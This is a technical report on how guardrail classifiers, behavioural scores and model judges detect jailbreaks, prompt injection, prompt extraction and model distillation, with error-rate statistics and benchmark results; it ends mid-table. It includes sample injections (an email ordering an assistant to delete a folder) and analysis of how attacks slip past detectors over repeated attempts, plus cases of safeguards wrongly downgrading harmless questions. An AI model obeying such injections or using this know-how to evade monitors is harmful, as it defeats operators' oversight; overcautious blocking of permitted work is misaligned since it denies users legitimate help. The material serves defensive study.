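# The Reliability of Guardrail Classifiers, Behavioural Scores and Model Judges in Detecting Attacks on AI Systems

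## What attacks are these detectors meant to catch, and where do they sit?

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Companies sell access to these models as chat assistants, coding agents and customer-service tools, and some users try to get things the operator forbids, such as instructions for a weapon, another customer's data or a cheap copy of the model itself. Operators handle too many messages to read them all, so they run automated detectors. A guardrail classifier labels single messages or exchanges. A behavioural score uses many events to rate an account, a session or a stream of traffic. A model judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to assess what a user asked or what an assistant answered.

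The first tools of this sort came from the moderation of online comments. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) presented a classifier that Meta built for AI conversations. They criticised existing moderation services for enforcing one fixed policy and not distinguishing a user's request from an assistant's answer. By 2026 operators were combining several detectors. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, uses both text classifiers and small classifiers that run on the model's internal states. Anthropic reports that it refuses 0.05% of production traffic.

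### The attacks

A jailbreak is an attempt by a user to make a model give help that its rules forbid. For example, an online bookshop might instruct its assistant never to reveal how a detective novel ends. A customer who claims to be the author's brother and to need the murderer's name for a family quiz is attempting a jailbreak, though a harmless one. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, separates single-turn jailbreaks, which take one message, from multi-turn jailbreaks, which are spread over a conversation. This matters for detection because a detector that reads one message at a time never processes a multi-turn attempt as a whole.

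Prompt injection is text that tries to replace the instructions a model should follow. Direct injection comes from the user, as when the bookshop's customer tells the assistant that the shop's instructions have expired and that it is now a weather service. Many jailbreaks include similar text, so the two categories overlap. Indirect injection comes from material that the model reads on the user's behalf. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that searches a mailbox and retrieves an email whose body tells it to delete a project folder. The user is the victim in this case, and a detector that reads only what the user typed would miss the attack.

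Attackers also try to extract hidden instructions or data. Operators usually give an assistant instructions that users do not see, and often access to private records. A customer might ask the bookshop's assistant to repeat everything the shop has told it, or to say what the previous customer ordered. Some leaks may follow from an ordinary request. Zhang and colleagues include authorisation failures in the document search behind an assistant, where the system retrieves a file that the user has no right to see.

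Model extraction means sending many queries to a model in order to train a copy from its answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to its Claude models, with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic published an approximation of a typical prompt, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to ground its insights in real data and complete reasoning. Any business might send that prompt, but it becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The three campaigns averaged roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy honest customer could also reach, so even the full history of one account may look unremarkable.

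Fraudulent accounts, which people open under false details, are therefore a target for detection in their own right. Anthropic found that fraudsters most often exploited its arrangements for education, security research and start-ups. Stolen accounts may also carry privileges that their real owners earned. OpenAI, for example, gives vetted security workers wider use of its models through a programme called Daybreak Blue. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on its current flagship model, Astra completed 2.4% of test requests for proof-of-concept exploits (small programs that show a software flaw to be usable) without that access and 92% with it. An attacker who holds a vetted person's login needs no jailbreak for such work. Borrowed logins can also be harmless, as when an employee uses a colleague's account to save the price of a subscription. Every message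 is then innocent, and only the place, the device or the hours might reveal the borrowing.

### Classifiers, scores and judges

Llama Guard is a typical guardrail classifier. It takes as input a list of forbidden categories, a conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the assistant's. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the categories that the text violates. The score is the probability that the model assigns to "unsafe" as its first word, and the detector flags anything that scores above a threshold chosen by the operator. An activation probe is a small classifier that does the same job using the guarded model's internal states instead of its text.

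A behavioural score is a number calculated from events, such as how many requests an account sends, their timing, their similarity to one another and earlier flags on the account. The content of the messages may contribute little. The signs Anthropic reported for the accounts it traced to DeepSeek included synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, neither of which appears in any prompt.

For judges, Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a general definition:

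R = P<sub>θ</sub>(X<sub>n</sub>, C)

In this formula, X<sub>n</sub> is the n items being assessed, C is the context (instructions, criteria and perhaps some worked examples), P<sub>θ</sub> is the language model with parameters θ, and R is the result, which can be a score, a label, a ranking or a written rationale. To detect attacks, an operator normally sets n to 1 and asks for a label. The formula doesn't specify when the judge runs or what question C contains. A live judge decides during use whether a message is an attack, while a success judge decides afterwards whether an attack succeeded. Al Masoud and colleagues draw a similar distinction between judges used for defence and judges used for evaluation. An error by a live judge denies a user an answer or gives one to an attacker, whereas an error by a success judge distorts the statistics, including those people use to choose among the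 other detectors.

Both guardrail classifiers and live judges can be language models, but a guardrail classifier has been further trained for its task, whereas a live judge has only been given a prompt. Llama Guard, for example, is a classifier built from a language model with seven billion parameters, which Meta trained further on roughly 10,500 labelled examples. Companies do not always distinguish the two terms. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) uses "classifiers" for both specially trained Claude models and Claude models with only a prompt, so a reader cannot tell from the word alone which kind produced a given flag.

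### One request through a deployed assistant

Suppose an office worker asks an assistant with access to her mailbox when the printer's invoice is due. Zhang and colleagues divide the handling of such a request into eight stages, and detectors can act at several of them.

Her message first reaches the operator's software, where a guardrail classifier or a live judge can check it before the main model processes it. At this stage the detector has only the wording of the request to assess, because the model hasn't answered yet.

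The software then passes the message to the model along with a list of available tools, and the model returns a plan to search the mailbox for "invoice". The software runs the search and gets back three emails. An indirect injection would enter at this point. Zhang and colleagues propose checks for tool results, such as whether the result contains unexpected fields or oversized strings, and whether text that should be data contains commands. The check for commands is hard to apply to email, because legitimate emails often contain them ("please pay by Friday"). The model may repeat this loop several times, and each pass produces a new result to screen.

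An activation probe can read the model's internal states while the model writes its answer. OpenAI runs such probes on Astra, and when they detect signs that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the text sent to the user until a separate check finishes. Probes require access to the model's internals, which a business that rents a model over the internet does not have. A classifier can also read the answer itself. Waiting for the complete answer gives the classifier more evidence but makes the user wait longer.

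Llama Guard's data show why answers should be checked separately from prompts. Meta's labellers marked 6,769 prompts and 7,447 answers as unsafe in a set of 13,997 prompt-answer pairs, so at least 678 unsafe answers followed safe prompts. An input classifier that labelled every prompt correctly would have passed all of these cases. The proportion doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary traffic, because Meta deliberately generated a mix of compliant and refusing answers.

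The office worker has her date, and the exchange is now part of her account's history. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together, for purposes that include monitoring harmful cyber use. This can reveal conduct that looks like a violation only in aggregate. The results of such monitoring can affect how the next request is handled. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of the model's safeguards from just before its release, describes a stricter refusal policy for accounts the company assesses as higher risk, along with monitors that take in more context.

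All of this depends on knowing which user produced each event. Many people reach a model through another company's product, and the model's provider may see only that company's account. Anthropic invites these companies, but does not require them, to send a scrambled identifier for each end user so that it can pinpoint violations more precisely. OpenAI's threat analysis for Astra includes users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products to do something harmful.

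Finally, detectors can run on stored logs. Nobody is waiting for a reply, so an operator can use slower and larger detectors. Anthropic, for example, pairs real-time classifiers that block with more powerful offline ones that identify jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks. An offline flag comes too late to stop the user from seeing an answer, but it can lead to a ban or expose a pattern that the live detectors missed.

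### Attempts, harmful content and successes

Two detectors may give the same conversation opposite labels and both be right, because detectors differ in whether they label the attempt, the content or the outcome.

| Case | Attempt at an attack? | Harmful content? | Successful attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user tries a jailbreak and the assistant refuses | Yes | In the request | No |
| The jailbreak works on the assistant, but an output classifier blocks the answer | Yes | Yes | No |
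| The jailbreak works and the user receives the forbidden help | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An editor pastes a hateful leaflet and asks for a summary for a news story | No | In the request | No |
| An email contains hidden commands, which the assistant ignores | Yes | Perhaps none | No |

Wang and colleagues put the definition of success into symbols. Write Assess(GR, X) for the verdict of the guardrail GR on the content X, and JUDGE(R, G) for the success judge's verdict on whether the response R meets the harmful goal G. A jailbreak succeeds only when

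Assess(GR, X) = allow and JUDGE(R, G) = True.

An attack succeeds only if the guardrail allows it and the main model then produces harmful output. The pass-guardrail rate is the share of attempts that the guardrail wrongly allows, and the attack success rate is the share that meet both conditions. Suppose an input classifier allows 40 of 100 jailbreak attempts and the main model refuses 30 of those. The pass-guardrail rate is then 40% and the attack success rate is 10%. The 30 refused attempts count as classifier errors but not as successful attacks. With a more compliant main model, the attack success rate would rise even though the classifier had not changed.

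Some published figures measure how often the model itself refuses attacks. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates don't show how often OpenAI's detectors would have flagged the same requests.

The definition of a successful attack also varies. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, and no attack drew answers to all eight target questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's. An attack that obtained seven of the eight would not count as a success. This test suits an operator worried about one technique that can extract dangerous knowledge across a whole field, but an operator for whom a single leaked answer is a disaster would need to count partial successes too.

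### What an operator does with a flag

A flag is a detector's decision that something is an attack. How many false alarms and missed attacks are tolerable depends on the action the operator attaches to a flag.

The mildest response to a flagged item is to send it to another detector. In this arrangement, called a cascade, a detector that uses little compute screens everything and passes suspicious items to one that uses more. If the first detector flags 5% of messages and the second clears nearly all of them, honest users notice at most a short delay. If a flag from the first detector instead triggered an immediate ban, one message in twenty could get its sender banned. The second detector can correct the first one's false alarms but not its misses, because an attack that the first detector passes never reaches the second.

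Operators have several options between those extremes. Anthropic can add instructions to Claude's prompt when a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, and in a narrow set of cases it stops the answer. A wrongly blocked user loses one reply and can rephrase, but the loss is larger in long automated tasks. OpenAI acknowledges that its checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to cybersecurity.

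Another response is to hand the flagged request to a weaker model. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* (Understanding AI, June 2026) describes how asking Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered such a downgrade, though the same question later got a normal answer. Anthropic had first planned to silently degrade some answers for users who wanted help training frontier language models, but switched to an open downgrade after protests. Silent degradation also makes detector errors harder to measure, because users who do not know they were flagged cannot report the mistake.

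Warnings, human review and bans apply to the person, and they usually rest on more than one event. Anthropic says that it investigates patterns of violations and reserves termination for severe cases. Human reviewers can correct a detector's false alarms, but the number of conversations they can read in a day limits how many flags an operator can usefully send them. A ban requires the strongest evidence because a wrongly banned customer may lose a tool they use for work. Bans can have little effect on an organised attacker. One network that Anthropic described ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and such networks replace each account the company bans.

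## What do a detector's error rates mean in practice?

An operator who wants to ban flagged accounts needs to know how many of them belong to attackers. That depends on how often the detector flags harmless items and how rare attacks are, as well as on the share of attacks it catches. Most of the usual measures are calculated from four counts, which the table gives for an invented service that receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are attacks.

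| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

| Measure | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless requests flagged | 9,990 / 999,000 = 1% |
| False-negative rate | Share of attacks not flagged | 100 / 1,000 = 10% |
| Precision | Share of flags that are right | 900 / 10,890 = 8% |
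| Flag rate | Share of all requests flagged | 10,890 / 1,000,000 = 1.1% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and detection rate | 1,800 / (1,800 + 9,990 + 100) = 0.15 |

The detection rate is one minus the false-negative rate, so it is 90% here. F1 is high only when precision and the detection rate are both high.

### Moving the threshold

These counts hold for one threshold. If the operator raises it, the detector flags fewer harmless requests and also fewer attacks, so the false-positive rate falls and the false-negative rate rises.

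*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that read a model's internal computation, measuring how many jailbreaks from twelve published families they caught at different false-alarm rates. An activation probe on Meta's open model Llama-3 caught 68% of the jailbreaks, averaged across the families, when its threshold was meant to flag 5% of real users' harmless prompts. It caught 42% when the threshold was meant to flag 1%, and none of the four detectors caught more than that at the 1% setting on any of the four models tested.

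A small change in a detector's threshold can greatly change how many attacks it catches. On the older Llama-2, a detector called MTK caught 11% of one jailbreak family at a threshold that flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and 100% at a threshold that flagged 7.6%, because the family's scores lay in a narrow band just below the first threshold. In other cases, a small change has almost no effect. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a prompt-injection detector and ran it on harmless prompts chosen to resemble attacks. It gave 32% of them a score of at least 0.9 out of 1 and 63% a score of at most 0.1. To stop flagging the high-scoring group, an operator would have to raise the threshold so far that the detector would also miss many real attacks.

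AUC summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt, so it doesn't depend on the threshold or the base rate. This makes it convenient for research but a poor guide to how a detector will perform in any particular setting. If every attack scores higher than 92% of harmless prompts and lower than the other 8%, the AUC is 0.92, but the detector catches no attacks at any false-positive rate below 8%.

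A detector can have a high AUC and still miss most attacks at a threshold set for few false positives. In tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, MTK on Llama-3 had an AUC of 0.918 for one jailbreak family but caught only 0.2% of those attacks at the threshold meant for a 5% false-positive rate. Of the 16 pairings of an internal detector with a model, 11 had at least one sizeable family with an AUC of 0.85 or more and a detection rate below 20%. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports that the models with the best overall ranking were not always the best at low false-positive rates.

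### When attacks are rare

The detector in the first table labels 99% of all requests correctly, and still 92% of its flags are wrong. There are 999 harmless requests for every attack, so a small error rate among the harmless requests produces more flags than a high detection rate among the attacks. Write b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate. Then

precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

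Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would increase precision only from 8% to 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.05%, with detection still at 90%, would reduce false flags from 9,990 to about 500 and raise precision to 64%. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) made this argument about software that monitors computer networks for break-ins, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems.

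An operator can also raise the base rate by checking only cases where attacks are more common. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through a similar example, in which the detector catches 90% of attacks. At a base rate of 0.1% and a false-positive rate of 1%, precision is 8.3%. Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold raises precision to 47.4%, and increasing the base rate tenfold raises it to 47.6%. Checking only high-value decisions, such as large transfers, may therefore help as much as using a much better detector, though it leaves all other decisions unchecked.

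At 8% precision, there are about eleven false flags for every true one. That may be tolerable in a cascade, but not where each flag triggers a ban.

F1 hides the problem because test sets usually contain a far higher share of attacks than real traffic does. On a test set of 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless items, the detector with the 1% false-positive rate catches 900 attacks and raises 10 false flags, for an F1 of 0.942. The detector with the 0.05% rate scores 0.947. Few readers of a results table would care about that difference, but on the invented service the first detector has 8% precision and the second has 64%.

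Shire and Kim's best detector had an F1 of 0.988 on test data resembling its training data. Its precision would be 89% if one item in ten were an attack, 43% at one in a hundred and 7% at one in a thousand. If a test set contains enough attacks, even a detector that flags everything gets a respectable F1. Goehausen and Sousa (2026) pooled 16 public benchmarks in *GATE AI*, a preprint from the company Constellation Network about its own detector. They calculated that flagging every item in the pool would give an F1 of 0.844, which implies that about 73% of the items were attacks.

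*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) recommends plotting precision against the detection rate when one class is rare. The advice is sound, but precision, like F1, depends on the share of attacks in the test set, so a plot drawn from a half-malicious set is misleading unless the counts are reweighted to a realistic base rate.

A detector's precision depends on the kind of harmless items it sees as well as on the base rate. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) studied detectors that look for agents (models that act through tools) which an attacker has taken over. One detector had an AUC of 0.879, but its precision was 7.6% when attacks made up 2% of the total. It flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs, 39% of harmless runs that were difficult to tell from attacks, and 22% of runs in which an attack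 had failed. Failed attacks count as negatives because the detector's task is to find hijacked agents, not attempts. The researchers set the threshold for an 80% detection rate. At that rate, precision would be about 12% if all the negatives were ordinary runs and about 4% if all were difficult ones. A precision figure therefore needs to be stated with the assumed base rate and mix of harmless traffic. Operators rarely know the base rate well, so giving a range for it is more honest than giving a single value.

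### What a low flag rate shows

An operator can measure the flag rate without knowing which flags are correct. The false-positive rate cannot exceed the flag rate divided by 1 − b, where b is the fraction of requests that are attacks. When attacks are rare, this limit is close to the flag rate itself. Anthropic reports that its combined system refuses 0.05% of production traffic, so it wrongly refuses at most 500 requests in every million.

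The flag rate gives no such assurance about missed attacks. A switched-off detector has a flag rate of zero. A system that flagged only 0.05% of traffic would miss at least half of the attacks if they made up 0.1% of traffic, as on the invented service, but could catch them all if they made up 0.01%. An outsider who sees only the flag rate cannot tell these situations apart.

### Repeated attempts

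Attackers can usually try again. Let m be the false-negative rate for one attempt and k the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the detector catches all of them with probability (1 − m)<sup>k</sup>, so the chance that it misses at least one is

1 − (1 − m)<sup>k</sup>.

If a detector misses 5% of attacks and each attempt is independent, the chance that it misses at least one is about 51% after 14 attempts and 95% after 60. With a miss rate of 0.5%, the chance passes 50% only after 139 attempts. An attack that the detector misses can still fail, because the main model may refuse it.

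Real attempts are not independent, so the chance that at least one gets past a detector can be higher or lower than the formula for independent attempts predicts. It can be lower because some requests are much harder to get through than others. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, derived the formula for repeated attempts at a single task and checked it against jailbreak data covering 159 harmful prompts. Each prompt followed the expected curve, but for most of the models the average success rate over all prompts rose more slowly, because a minority of prompts almost never succeeded. Suppose half of an attacker's possible requests get past the detector one time in ten, and the other half never do. The average miss rate is 5%, but after 60 attempts at a randomly chosen request, the chance of at least one miss is about 50%, not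 the 95% expected if every attempt had an independent 5% chance.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this variation with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over probabilities with two parameters, α and β. They apply it to attack success, but the algebra is the same for misses. The average chance of at least one success in N attempts is

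1 − Γ(α + β)Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β)Γ(α + β + N)],

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. For large N the chance of complete failure shrinks in proportion to N<sup>−α</sup>, so a small α, meaning many nearly impossible requests, makes the risk grow slowly. With α = 0.5 and β = 9.5 the average miss rate is again 5%, but the chance of a miss is 37% after 14 attempts and 63% after 60. The ranking of attacks can change as well. Feng and colleagues found one method that succeeded less often than another on a single attempt and more often within 15.

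Attempts can also depend on each other for reasons unrelated to the request. If a classifier always gives identical text the same score, repeating a message it has caught gains the attacker nothing. An attacker who learns from refusals may do better on the tenth attempt than on the first, but the operator learns from the attempts too. At a 5% miss rate, an account that makes 14 attempts will collect about 13 flags, and a ban after the third would end the sequence early, at least until the attacker opened another account. The formula is useful as a warning about small miss rates, but it is a poor forecast for any particular attacker.

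False positives also accumulate over repeated checks. Someone who sends 100 harmless messages past a detector with a 1% false-positive rate has a 63% chance of at least one flag, again assuming independence. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, collected 339 harmless tool results from 97 agent tasks, about 3.5 per task. At its default threshold, the PIGuard detector flagged 29.5% of the results and at least one result in 59.8% of the tasks, so an operator who stopped each task at its first flag would have stopped most of them. If flags were independent and every task had the same number of results, about 70% of tasks would have had a flag. The actual figure is lower partly because tasks differ in length and false flags can cluster.

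### How much data a low rate needs

If a developer tests 6,000 harmless items and gets no false flags, the true false-flag rate could still be above zero. If that rate is f, the chance of seeing no flags in n items is (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>. This chance falls to 5% when f is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 6,000 items, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is therefore about 0.05%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this calculation, called the rule of three, to medical researchers who have observed no side effects in more than 30 patients.

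On the invented service, a detector that raises no false flags on 6,000 test items could raise anywhere from zero to about 500 per million requests, and its precision could be anywhere from 100% down to 64%. To lower the upper limit on the false-flag rate to 0.01%, the developer would need 30,000 items with no false flags. The same rule applies to missed attacks, so a detector that catches all 60 attacks in a test may still have a miss rate of 5%.

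Small samples also make error rates uncertain when the error count isn't zero. Shire and Kim put the false-positive rate of their best detector at 1.24%, with a 95% interval from 0.70% to 1.62%. If one item in a thousand were an attack and the detector caught nearly all attacks, precision would be about 12% at the lower end of that interval and 6% at the upper end. Tehabsim and colleagues measured false-positive rates on 500 prompts, so a rate of 1% meant five wrongly flagged prompts.

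The rule of three assumes that the items are a random sample of the traffic the detector will be used on and that their labels are right. If one in a thousand items in the harmless set were a mislabelled attack, a perfect detector would appear to have a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Adding more data with the same rate of labelling errors wouldn't correct that figure.

### Comparing detectors

Two detection rates are comparable only at the same false-positive rate. In the Llama-2 results of Tehabsim and colleagues, the detector GradSafe caught 22% of jailbreaks on average with a threshold meant to give a 1% false-positive rate, and 70% with one meant to give 5%. Another detector, MTK, caught 13% and 57% at the same settings. GradSafe did better at both, but a table that listed MTK at 5% and GradSafe at 1% would show MTK far ahead, with 57% against 22%.

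Even when two detectors are compared at the same false-positive rate, which one does better can depend on the rate chosen. On Llama-3, the activation probe beat MTK 42% to 17% at a 1% false-positive rate, but MTK won 74% to 68% at 5%. The 5% result is not relevant to an operator who can tolerate only one false flag in a hundred.

Readers cannot make any such comparison if a developer publishes a detection rate without its threshold or false-positive rate. Using each detector's default threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the defaults produce very different false-positive rates. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of Liu's harmless results at its default threshold. When he raised the threshold to bring the false-positive rate down to 1%, it caught only 2.1% of the prompt injections in one of his test sets. Another detector, from Horizon-Labs, flagged none of the harmless results at its default and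 caught 82.2% of the injections at the 1% rate.

Choosing a new threshold for each test set causes a different distortion. The same detector may score harmless code and harmless email differently. A developer can set a separate threshold for each and report a 1% false-positive rate on both, but an operator who receives code and email in one stream normally has a single threshold. At that threshold, the detector may flag too much harmless content of one kind or miss attacks in the other, and the separately tuned results don't show this.

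Goehausen and Sousa object to both practices. Their commercial interest calls for caution about how their own product ranks, but their statistical point doesn't depend on that ranking. They use one threshold for all 16 benchmarks, but when they compare their detector with a competitor's, they adjust the threshold to match the false-positive rate the competitor published for that dataset. Where the competitor published no rate, some comparisons use 1%, which may not be the rate at which the competitor's figure was measured. They also acknowledge that choosing a threshold on the same items used for scoring makes their detector look slightly better than it is. Liu, who works at a university, also chooses thresholds this way for his 1% comparisons and notes that it favours the detectors.

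A stricter procedure sets the threshold before testing. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) uses the 99th percentile of a detector's scores on ordinary harmless prompts, which should give a 1% false-positive rate on prompts of that kind, and keeps that threshold in every later test. The results then include the errors an operator would see after choosing a threshold in advance. These errors can be large. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on a curated collection of harmless instructions, but on prompts from real users it flagged between 12% and 27% of harmless messages, depending on the model.

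## How do guardrail classifiers work, and how do they score on public tests?

The three main designs for guardrail classifiers are small text encoders, fine-tuned language models and activation probes. Each learns from labelled examples and produces a score between 0 and 1, to which operators apply a threshold. The designs differ in the inputs they accept and in how much computing each check needs.

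### Small text encoders

Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is a typical encoder. It labels text as malicious if the text is an attempt to override the instructions a model should follow, and as benign otherwise. It comes in two sizes, with 22 million and 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

The developer of such a detector begins with an encoder that has already learned general patterns of language from ordinary text, adds a final layer with one output for each label, and trains the whole on examples of attacks and harmless messages. If the two outputs are z<sub>A</sub> for an attack and z<sub>H</sub> for a harmless message, the score is

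p = e<sup>z<sub>A</sub></sup> / (e<sup>z<sub>A</sub></sup> + e<sup>z<sub>H</sub></sup>).

Training adjusts the classifier's parameters to reduce the sum of −log p over attacks and −log(1 − p) over harmless messages, where p is the score the classifier gives each message. This penalises confident mistakes heavily. An attack with a score of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with a score of 0.01 adds 4.6.

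Software splits the message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the encoder turns each token into a list of numbers. Successive layers adjust each token's numbers based on those of all the other tokens, and the final layer converts the result into p. The encoder does this in one pass and generates no text. A pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the larger Prompt Guard 2 needs about a ninetieth as much computation as a model with eight billion parameters. An operator can therefore run it on every message and on every email that an assistant opens.

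Prompt Guard 2 accepts up to 512 tokens at a time, or a few hundred English words. The operator has to split longer documents into pieces, which the encoder scores separately. The encoder also has no input for the operator's own rules, so the bookshop that wants to keep the endings of its novels secret can't give it that rule. Even a perfect detector of this kind would pass a customer's request for the murderer's name or a polite request for instructions on making a poison, because neither tries to override an instruction.

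### Fine-tuned language models

To train a guardrail such as Llama Guard, developers give a language model examples that each contain a policy, a conversation and the correct answer, such as "unsafe" followed by the code of a category. Training raises the probability that the model gives to each token of that answer. If the answer has n tokens, t<sub>1</sub> to t<sub>n</sub>, and x is everything before it, the quantity to be reduced is

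L = −(1/n) Σ log p(t<sub>i</sub> | x, t<sub>1</sub>, …, t<sub>i−1</sub>).

The model produces its score, the probability of "unsafe", in one pass. To get the category as well, the operator lets the model keep generating text, which takes another pass for each token.

Because the policy is part of the input, this design can apply rules that an encoder cannot represent. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, takes a policy written by the operator, so the bookshop could include its rule about endings. The model can also process several turns of a conversation and judge an answer in light of the question. Its verdict is based only on the text it receives, so the age of the account and yesterday's conversation don't affect the verdict unless the operator adds them.

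Generating a verdict of one or two tokens adds little to the time a guardrail model needs to process the conversation. Some newer guardrails write out their reasoning first, which takes longer. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) describe one of these, the eight-billion-parameter ARBITER, in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*. It writes the strongest innocent interpretation of a prompt, then the strongest harmful one, then a comparison of the two, and finally a label. The researchers limit the length of each part to reduce the delay.

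Reasoning also complicates training. The formula above gives every token the same weight, so in an answer with 300 tokens of reasoning and a one-token label, the label gets about 0.3% of the total weight. Islam and colleagues average the loss within each part of the answer before adding the parts together, so the label's weight no longer shrinks as the reasoning gets longer. They report that their own guardrail, ARBITER, beat others on three datasets, but acknowledge that earlier reasoning guardrails didn't consistently beat those that answer directly. They also warn that written reasoning can sound plausible without being the real basis for the label.

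### Activation probes

While a language model processes a message, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token, called activations. In a model with eight billion parameters, the list often has 4,096 entries. To build a probe, a developer runs labelled prompts through the guarded model, records the activations at a chosen layer and token, and fits a formula known as logistic regression:

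p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(w·h + b)</sup>).

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. The term w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. When w·h + b is 0, the score is 0.5, and when it is 3, the score is about 0.95. The developer chooses w and b to reduce the same penalty used for an encoder, and leaves the guarded model unchanged.

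A probe of this size has 4,097 parameters and needs about 8,000 operations per check. The guarded model already performs around 16 billion operations for each token, so the probe adds negligible delay, and the operator can score an answer token by token as the model generates it. A probe can also use what the model has already computed about the conversation, which a separate encoder would have to recompute from the text.

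The formula can only add up evidence, so it can represent "both of these features are present" but not "exactly one of them is present". Suppose an email is suspicious when its body and signature are in different languages. A probe with one input for the body's language and another for the signature's couldn't capture this rule, because either language is harmless when it appears in both places. It would succeed only if the guarded model had already computed the mismatch as a separate feature.

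A probe is also tied to one version of one model. When the developer trains the guarded model further, its activations shift, and the probe's old weights and threshold may no longer suit them. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes one such failure, in which the false-positive rate and the detection rate both fall. An operator who watches only the flag rate may not notice that more attacks are getting through, because a drop in flags could also mean that fewer attacks were attempted.

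### TRACE: 18 guardrails on three kinds of text

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 18 guardrails in *TRACE*, a test published in August. The guardrails were all language models trained or adapted for the task. The test covered prompts, final responses and reasoning traces, which are the working notes some models write before answering. A trace can be harmful even when the answer is not. In one example, a model refused to explain how to hide a chemical spray from airport security, but its trace had already described ways to do it.

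The researchers work at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology and at the oil company Aramco, neither of which has a guardrail in the test. They took 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese from two existing collections. The unsafe prompts come from S-Eval, which covers nine categories of risk and ten types of attack, and the harmless ones are real users' messages from WildChat. Four models then wrote traces and answers, two with their usual safety training and two edited to remove their tendency to refuse. This gave 5,000 complete sets of prompt, trace and answer.

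Three larger language models labelled every item as safe or unsafe, and each item took the majority label. People relabelled 1,000 of the sets, and their agreement with these labels was 0.84 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is good for a subject with so many borderline cases, though some of the remaining disagreements will count as guardrail errors.

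PolyGuard-8B, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), had the best balance on prompts, missing 9.58% of the unsafe ones and flagging 9.11% of the safe ones. Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard-8B did best on final responses, where it missed 10.60% of the unsafe ones and flagged 14.76% of the safe ones. It was also the most balanced on traces, with 13.65% missed and 15.77% wrongly flagged. Even these error rates would be hard to manage in a busy service. At PolyGuard-8B's false-positive rate, the hypothetical service with a million requests would get about 91,000 false flags.

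Other guardrails did much worse, and in different directions. Google's ShieldGemma models and Llama Guard 2 had far more trouble with false positives, whereas Llama Guard 1, 3 (in its larger version) and 4, WildGuard, NVIDIA's Nemotron guard and gpt-oss-safeguard mainly missed unsafe content. Limits on the error rates of the weakest ones follow from their F1 scores. If d is the detection rate, f the false-positive rate and r the number of safe prompts per unsafe one, then

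F1 = 2d / (1 + d + rf).

PolyGuard's figures imply that r, the ratio of safe to unsafe prompts, is about 0.87. Llama Guard 1 had an F1 of 39.9% on prompts and a higher rate of misses than of false positives, so it must have missed between 62% and 75% of the unsafe prompts. The smaller ShieldGemma had an F1 of 49.4% and a higher rate of false positives than of misses, so it must have flagged more than half of the safe prompts and missed more than a third of the unsafe ones. Flagging every prompt would have given an F1 of about 70%, and five of the 18 detectors scored below that.

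The table gives F1 in per cent for ten of the guardrails. The last column covers only prompts that disguise a request by encoding it.

| Guardrail | Prompts | Reasoning traces | Final responses | Encoded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1, 7B | 39.9 | 24.3 | 34.7 | 0.0 |
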